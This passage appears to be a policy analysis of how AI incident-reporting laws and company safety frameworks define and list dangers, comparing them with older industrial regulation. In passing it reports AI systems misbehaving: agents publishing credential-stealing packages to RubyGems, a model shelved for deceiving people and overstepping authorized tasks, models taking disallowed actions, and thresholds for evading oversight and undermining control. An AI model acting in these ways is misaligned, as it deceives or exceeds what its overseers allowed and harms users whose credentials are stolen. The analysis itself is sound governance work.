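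The European Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and so does the code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. The code sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. But neither document binds a court, and a company could argue that the act does not cover a model it never released in Europe. The act's separate duty for high-risk AI systems, in Article 73, also applies only when there is a serious incident.

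OpenAI did not report every such episode to the AI Office. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report this.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is injured or killed. Other catastrophic harm counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report that a foreign government had stolen a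 powerful model's weights.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely adopts California's definition. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader. It would have covered events such as the escape of a model's weights or a critical failure of controls if they demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

| Law | Deadline | Must a developer report a dangerous capability before it causes harm? |
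|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Generally not as an incident, unless it leads to something like a cybersecurity breach |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if the model deceives its developer in the way described above |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Largely the same as California |

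Suppose a company discovers a month after release that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but nobody has used it that way. Under rules like section 15(b), the company would have to report this within a day of understanding what it had found. None of the three AI laws clearly treats the discovery as a reportable incident, although their provisions on risk assessment may eventually reveal it. California, for instance, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Those summaries might not mention a model's usefulness to outside criminals, and LawAI points out that a developer can limit what officials learn from them by assessing its models less thoroughly.

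Section 15(b) would not cover an unreleased model either, because it applies only to products already in commerce. The chemical reporting duty is a closer precedent, since EPA applies it even to chemicals still in research and development.

If developers had to report every worrying capability, a small state office could receive so many reports that officials would miss the important ones, as NHTSA did with GM. AI companies and outside researchers are already investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior by advanced models, according to an Axios report that LawAI cites. A narrower duty might require a report when test results reasonably support the conclusion that a model could cause severe harm of any kind. The company would still have to judge whether its results met that standard, as manufacturers do under section 15(b).

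LawAI would rather have California rely mainly on observable events, including theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. Developers would have to report these events even if nobody was harmed, and the state's emergency services office could add new kinds of event by regulation. LawAI also proposes a catch-all for near misses and anything else that the developer considers important to public safety. This would cover some hazards that nobody has listed, but a duty based on the developer's opinion gives the developer a reason to avoid forming one. Section 15(b) deals with that problem by holding a company responsible for what it would have learned from a reasonable investigation. LawAI would address it by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

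The state would also need to be able to investigate reported incidents. SB 53 requires only a short description of an incident and does not authorize the emergency services office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. LawAI recommends letting the office compel records and testimony and bring in outside experts to examine the systems involved. In Executive Order N-9-26, Governor Gavin Newsom has asked state officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

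## What do AI safety frameworks and laws list, and what do they leave open?

AI incident laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Before release, developers decide what to test a model for, and mostly test for dangers they have already listed. The four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework that Google has published since 2024 show how one company amends its list.

The current version, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as still the newest in late September. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google also tested the model against a kind of level introduced in version 3.1. Google does not appear to have published a later version by early December.

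### How Google sets its levels

Google's staff start from a harm and work backwards. They identify the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm, then ask what a model would need to be able to do, at a minimum, for each path to work. That minimum set of abilities becomes a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Version 3.1 also has Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are meant to catch harm that is "significant but not severe". Google sorts the levels into four domains:

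| Domain | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable result | None |
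| AI research and misalignment | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI | Is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control |

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that passes it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to an extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Alert thresholds are therefore used to forecast severe harm, whereas tracked levels concern smaller harms.

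If a model reaches a critical level, Google's staff must write a safety case, and an internal body must approve the case before general release. The list thus determines when a goal-based duty begins, much as mileage and location did in the American pipeline rules. If a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may count that in favor of approval, as a reason to think its own release adds little risk.

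*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but points out that Google never explains the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm, which is almost the only difference between the two weapons levels. The commentary also calls the tracked level for evading oversight "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

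### The open step and the closed step

Google describes five steps: identify risks, assess the model's capabilities, apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

The first step is open-ended. Staff consider a wide range of risks, drawing on internal expertise and outside research, and Google says it will keep looking for new domains and update its approach "as appropriate". In the second step, staff compare the model only with the critical and tracked levels that already exist. The last step relies on the same levels, so a model that reaches none of them "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and deployment. Google says such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

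That reasoning works only if the levels cover every important route to harm. Suppose a researcher notices that a new model could help someone crash a financial market without hacking or manipulating people. The framework does not require Google to delay the model while drafting a new level. Unless Google amends the framework first or stops the release some other way, the model passes because it reaches no listed level.

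Google also applies its AI Principles and general safety practices to risks outside the framework, and says these may lead to stricter safeguards. The Gemini 4 Argon report includes a "holistic" assessment of loss-of-control risk and a separate alignment assessment for cheating and overreach, so the company examines more than the framework's levels. But the framework leaves a gap in what it commits Google to do with the results.

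The acceptance rule could also miss risks that come from a combination of abilities. A fraud scheme might need moderate hacking ability and moderate skill at manipulation, and a model could have both while staying below the critical level in each domain. Google says its assessments take account of abilities that cut across domains, such as planning and using tools, which should help, but it has no critical level for a model that falls just short in two domains at once.

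Monitoring after release might reveal a hazard that nobody expected. Google's wording on this also mostly concerns the listed hazards, since it refers to learning from incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains".

### Four versions in 23 months

Google DeepMind (2024) began with seven critical levels in four domains. Every version since has also had seven levels in total, counting exploratory and tracked ones, but their content has changed a lot:

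| Version | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 17, 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | |
| 2.0, February 4, 2025 | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; deceptive alignment (exploratory) | Autonomy; a level for helping experts develop novel biological threats |
| 3.0, September 22, 2025 | Harmful manipulation (exploratory); the rule that a model below every critical level is acceptable | A level for automating cyberattacks on poorly defended organizations |
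| 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Two tracked levels | Misalignment as a separate domain; a level for models that could undermine control even under monitoring |

Google made these revisions seven to nine months apart, which is far quicker than the last review of the select agent list, and no disaster had to happen first. But Google had already thought of most of the hazards it added. Version 1.0 listed misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for later versions, and the next version included both. The revisions show that Google can add a known hazard quickly, but they are little evidence of how long it would take to add one it had not anticipated.

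Google has also removed items from its framework. In version 2.0, it explained that a new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the serious risk from autonomous models. Version 3.1 made the first of that section's two levels a tracked level, in nearly the same words, and left out the second. The second level had marked the point at which monitoring a model's written reasoning would no longer be enough, and Google had said it was still researching what to do about models that reached it.

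Several definitions no longer include numbers. The first AI research level originally gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. Version 2.0 changed this to roughly doubling the rate of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, and since version 3.0 the definition has required only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The main cyberattack level also no longer specifies a tenfold reduction in an attacker's costs. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. In Diver's terms, the new wording may be more congruent, but it is less transparent, and an outsider would find it harder to show that a model had reached a given level.

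Google has also softened its promises about pausing development or deployment. In version 1.0 of its framework, the company said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause one or the other or add further protocols. Version 2.0 said that a response plan "may involve" a pause. Later versions drop this language, although a model at a listed level still needs internal approval before general release. Google also promised in version 3.0 to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only to review it.

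### What other developers list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) has four thresholds. The first covers AI systems that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to invent new kinds. The third covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out damaging sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, for now mainly research on AI itself. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation.

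Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under early versions of the policy, the company committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

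Under Anthropic's current policy, a model is not automatically acceptable because it falls below every threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report in which it explains how it chose the threats to assess, judges the overall level of risk, and states whether the benefits justify it. A danger outside the four thresholds can therefore count against a model if Anthropic's staff think of it. One of the eight claims in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic therefore has to defend the completeness of the misalignment part of its list, and a reviewer can dispute it.

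The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the list testable but excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for threats that do not meet the criteria, including models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

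OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in that same version, and Google added harmful manipulation five months later. The two companies had access to much the same research, so whether a hazard is listed depends partly on who drafts the list.

### The European code and three statutes

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, to cover significant effects on the European market from the most capable general-purpose models, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate such risks, so their duty is fairly close to a general one. Whether a developer has this duty depends largely on how much computation was used to train the model. The act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate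 models below that figure.

The act's code of practice makes the broad duty more specific by naming four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks. If they find one, they must analyze it and set criteria for accepting it, as they do for the four named risks. The code therefore links the search for risks to the decision about whether to accept them, which Google's framework does not clearly do, but it cannot help with a risk that the search misses.

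Google has signed the code, and the four domains in its framework now nearly match the code's four risks. It added manipulation about ten weeks after the code appeared in July 2025. Version 3.0 of the framework also referred to "systemic risk", the European legal term. Flynn and colleagues attribute the addition of manipulation to Google's own research, but the code probably had some influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to show that they comply with the European and Californian rules, according to the GovAI commentary, whereas Google apparently uses one framework for everything.

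California's SB 53 is narrower. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" uses the same minimum number of casualties or amount of damage as its incident-reporting rules, and the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

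- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition might not cover a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people if a criminal closely directs the model carrying it out, because a human is overseeing the attack. It also might not cover a disaster caused by mass manipulation. But the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for not following it. A company's own framework can therefore bind it, much as an accepted safety case binds a British offshore operator. New York's RAISE Act again largely follows California's law.

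| Instrument | Which models or developers | Named dangers | Provision for other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Google's most capable models | Four domains | A continuing search, with no stated effect on approval |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public models and some internal ones | Four thresholds | Risk Reports must explain the choice of threats and judge overall risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's most capable models | Three tracked categories | Research categories that OpenAI may promote |
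| EU AI Act and code | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Four specified risks | Signatories must search for others and set criteria for accepting them |
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Three kinds of conduct, above a minimum level of harm | None required |
| RAISE Act | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | None required |

The compute thresholds only determine which models a law covers. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would not be covered in California, although it would be equally dangerous in both places.

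### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

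These are faults in how a model tends to behave, whereas a capability threshold describes what it is able to do. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no tracked category for deception or for overstepping instructions. The public accounts of the decision mention only the alignment tests, so a listed capability threshold was probably not the main reason for it. A threshold may have played an indirect part, since the framework also discusses safeguards against misaligned models once their capabilities are high enough.

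OpenAI had foreseen the problem, since it had a test for it and a standard that the model failed. It stopped the release for a reason outside its published list of dangerous capabilities. Under a rule like Google's, a model with the same faults would have counted as acceptable if it was below every listed level, and the company would have needed some other policy to stop it.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

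Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research led directly to its announcement in November 2026. The company treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation. For the second test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, and automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

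Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the rate has doubled when that gain takes only one year. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less.

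On November 9 Anthropic stated in the system card for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

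METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used nonpublic data to examine the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In February, Anthropic had said that ruling out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

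Meeting the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy calls for ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of AI development. It also calls for a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out important information. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, it must delay its work until it has a strong safety argument, but a clear lead is hard to show.

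On November 30 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which has a section on the company's voluntary actions. The threshold may have added to the concern behind the pause, but the decision looks discretionary. Since April the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, whether or not a model has reached a listed level.

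## How far do these precedents carry over to AI thresholds?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused its releases largely at their own discretion. Many people who write about AI regulation want the law to leave companies less discretion and have looked at how older industries are regulated, but they disagree about which approach to copy.

### Principles first, then rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks of the most advanced models to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely monitor how companies complied, perhaps by basing staff permanently in their offices, and would replace more of the principles with rules as good practice became clearer. A few specific rules, such as reporting requirements, could come immediately because officials already know roughly what information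 they want from developers, whereas there is no agreed best way yet to test for dangerous capabilities.

This plan assumes that developers know more than regulators but have weak incentives to be careful, and that judging a developer's safety practices is easier than writing rules for them. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules, possibly including a list of forbidden capabilities, might be better if adequate safety measures already existed, if outsiders could improve those measures as well as developers can, and if legal certainty were a main goal.

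The evidence for this sequence from older industries is mixed. American nuclear regulation developed in the reverse order, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, and so did British offshore law. The closest match is American deepwater oil production, where operators had to submit risk plans from 1995 because no rules existed. The move to rules can also stall, as it has with workplace heat.

AI testing may not mature in the way the plan requires either. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model scored so high on many of the company's most objective tests that the results were no longer very informative. The company had to rely more on trends and staff impressions. If tests keep becoming less informative in this way, regulators may find it harder to write precise thresholds in a few years than they do now.

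### Management duties and safety cases

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) favors management duties, which would require AI companies to search for risks much as American pipeline operators do. Fixed rules could still cover well-understood problems, for example by requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks how to self-harm. To support management duties, the paper cites research that found less toxic pollution in states that required prevention planning, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to plan for hazards. Both harms are common enough to count, so these findings are weaker evidence about whether such duties prevent catastrophes.

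*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, recommends that developers write safety cases and use them in deployment decisions. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes linking safety cases to companies' threshold policies so that each can be used to correct the other. For example, a company might add a threshold for a danger that its safety case could not rule out.

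Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In AI safety cases, the usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing dangerous in it. But engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case should fit one system and change with it. That would be a problem for a plan that ends in rules, but rules and safety cases can perhaps coexist, since British offshore operators write safety cases and must also install certain shutdown valves.

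### Liability and the duty of care

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence, the general law of careless injury, as the main basis for AI liability because courts can apply it to whatever a general-purpose model does. If a model did something closely resembling a deliberate wrong or a crime, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless.

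American courts can also find a company negligent for doing what everyone else in its industry does. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. They argue that voluntary AI standards could therefore carry legal weight. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the case to AI records, arguing that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them.

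A developer could respond by keeping fewer logs. Ramakrishnan worries about this kind of incentive because fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious weakness when society depends on those companies to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts also need the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

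### Why some people want a number

Companies often complain that a duty of care does not tell them what to do. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), describes one proposed duty of reasonable care for chatbot developers as "vague", although the bill would have a federal agency set minimum safeguards. The bill also sets a numerical threshold for the most powerful models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators generally focus on computing power and on large, wealthy companies so that few companies bear the burden.

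California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how a clear computing threshold can leave out models that may be just as capable as those it covers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, recounts that an early version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed this clause after technology companies objected. The final bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

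Analysts had projected that the price of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At the 2029 price, a model would need more than three times as many operations to reach the bill's $100 million threshold. The bill would have covered less every year as prices fell, and state officials had no power to lower the threshold.

### Where the comparison is weak

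In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) write that researchers have mostly chosen precedents for AI by intuition. They instead scored American federal agencies on features such as expertise and use of risk assessments. The EPA came first by a wide margin, and several financial regulators also scored highly. Oil rigs and reactors may get too much attention because their disasters are so memorable.

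Offshore operators understood their platforms better than the government did, and AI companies have a similar advantage. Schuett and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff are usually best at drawing out what its model can do. But petroleum engineers could explain how a blowout happens, while AI developers often learn what a model can do by trying it. Anthropic disclosed that it had found mistakes late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have made it underestimate the model. A duty limited to hazards the company knows about would therefore miss more hazards in AI than offshore.

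Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) benefits from counting near misses such as small gas leaks because a small leak can become a large explosion. AI companies can log nearly everything their models do, and Anthropic has reported rare cases of models taking actions they were clearly not allowed to take. Such cases might serve as near misses for loss of control. Biological weapons have no obvious equivalent, since a novice who gets halfway to making one may leave no trace. Coglianese and Crum suggest a central, compulsory reporting system, which would help mainly with the kinds of failure that also happen on a small scale.

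**Whether the system stays the same.** A British offshore operator thoroughly reviews its safety case every five years and needs approval for significant changes. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company announced a limited release six weeks later. HSE, the offshore safety regulator, may spend longer than that on one safety case. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would treat some changes in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights or adding a feature, as reasons for a new risk assessment. But a user who finds a better way to prompt a model can make it more capable without the developer changing anything.

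*Safety cases for frontier AI* lists regulators' capacity to review safety cases as one of the main challenges. The task is easier because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, whereas HSE had to assess 216 offshore cases in its first round. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators can monitor these companies without a huge expansion of government. The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work to licensed private verifiers, who would lose their licenses if new technology made their methods obsolete.

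Reviewers would still lack the standards that offshore inspectors rely on, and the result of the ALARP calculation would depend heavily on uncertain probabilities. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe looks infinite and suggest that ALARP eases the problem, but it does so only if someone can estimate the probability. Suppose a precaution reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths. Using HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £181 billion. If the reduction is one in a billion, the limit is £181 million, and nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to tell which limit applies.

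Reporting duties suit hosted models fairly well because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, which is much easier than recalling two million dehumidifiers. Once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, there is no practical way to recall them, so open models need more scrutiny before release.

### A capability nobody listed

Suppose a company is using a new model internally and plans to release it in three weeks. An employee asks it for help investing the company's cash, and the model produces a plan for ordinary-looking trades that could freeze the market for government bonds. The plan involves no hacking, deception or weapons, and a person would place the trades, so it falls outside every listed domain. The employee repeats the request and gets the same result.

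The five regimes below are adapted to AI. For example, the recognized-hazard duty here protects the public as well as employees, and the reporting duty covers unreleased models.

| Regime | Who must act | On what evidence | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Nobody | The model reaches no listed level | No deadline |
| List with a catch-all | The company, or an official who hears about it | Reason to believe the harm could be as severe as the listed ones | Before release |
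| Recognized-hazard duty | The company | Its own knowledge of the danger, plus a feasible precaution | At once, though an inspector may come only after harm |
| Safety case | The company, then the regulator | A revised argument that the model is acceptably safe | Before release, or before further internal use if the case covers it |
| Reporting duty | The employee, then a responsible manager | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the model is dangerous | Up to 16 working days on the consumer-product timetable |

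Under the closed list, the outcome depends on whether managers choose to do more than they must, as they sometimes do. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The company stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, had not required this restriction. But Anthropic had already expected to need cyber tests and had arranged them, so the case shows that discretion can work when a company has foreseen the danger.

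A catch-all would bring the bond-market capability within the rules, but someone would have to decide whether a frozen market is as bad as, say, a chemical attack. The wording also matters. The FRONTIER Act has verifiers weigh a model's benefits against its "catastrophic risk", but this is narrower than a general duty because the Act defines that risk by much the same three routes as California's SB 53. Trades placed by a person would therefore probably not count, however much damage they did. The European code's duty to look for other systemic risks would fit this case better.

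The recognized-hazard duty depends on the employee's discovery. Before Monday, the company had probably broken no duty, since neither it nor its industry knew of the danger. Afterwards, its own records would prove that it knew, and delaying the release is an obviously feasible precaution. A regulator would therefore have an easier case than OSHA usually has with heat. But the regulator may never see those records, and a manager who understands the law might discourage employees from repeating such tests.

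Under the safety case regime, the company may not release the model until the regulator accepts its argument, so uncertainty delays the release. The response team can start from the existing safety case. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a team that checks a safety case after someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards. But here the safety case would contain nothing about bond markets, so the team would have to write a new argument. If the safety case covered only public release, as many AI proposals do, staff could keep using the model in the meantime.

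The reporting deadline could come too late, since a company that used all 16 working days would notify the regulator the day after the release. A repeatable test should start the final 24 hours much earlier, but companies may dispute when a period begins. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic missed the deadline in its own policy. Whether it did depends partly on when Mythos Preview counted as deployed. A report also does not stop a release unless the regulator has the power to delay it and staff who can understand the finding within days.

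### Lists or duties?

The main argument for lists is that they are easier to enforce. Once a company has named a capability, it can design a test, assign someone to run it and let outsiders check the result. Under a broad duty, a company with billions of dollars at stake first judges whether its own model is safe enough. A regulator with fewer experts and less information judges next, and it may lose in court even when the danger is real, as OSHA has over heat. Companies had already thought to test for two of the problems that led them to hold back models in 2026, hacking ability and deception. If that pattern continues, a list could cover most serious dangers, provided that an agency can amend it as quickly as BIS amends its chip thresholds.

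Supporters of duties doubt that it will continue. Coglianese and Crum cite a database of more than 1,000 risks from AI, far too many to give each its own threshold. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) objects that regulation based on predefined levels of risk assumes that people can list the risks in advance. This objection also applies to safety cases, whose writers have to think of a hazard before they can argue about it. It applies less to a duty to keep monitoring a model and report what turns up.

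A new capability is also likely to appear first inside the company. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their best systems internally for long periods without regulators knowing, and that staff could ignore inconvenient findings, as Japan's nuclear industry did before Fukushima. Under a closed list, the employee in the example has no duty to tell anyone. If thieves copied the model's weights that week, adding bond markets to the list afterwards would not undo the theft.
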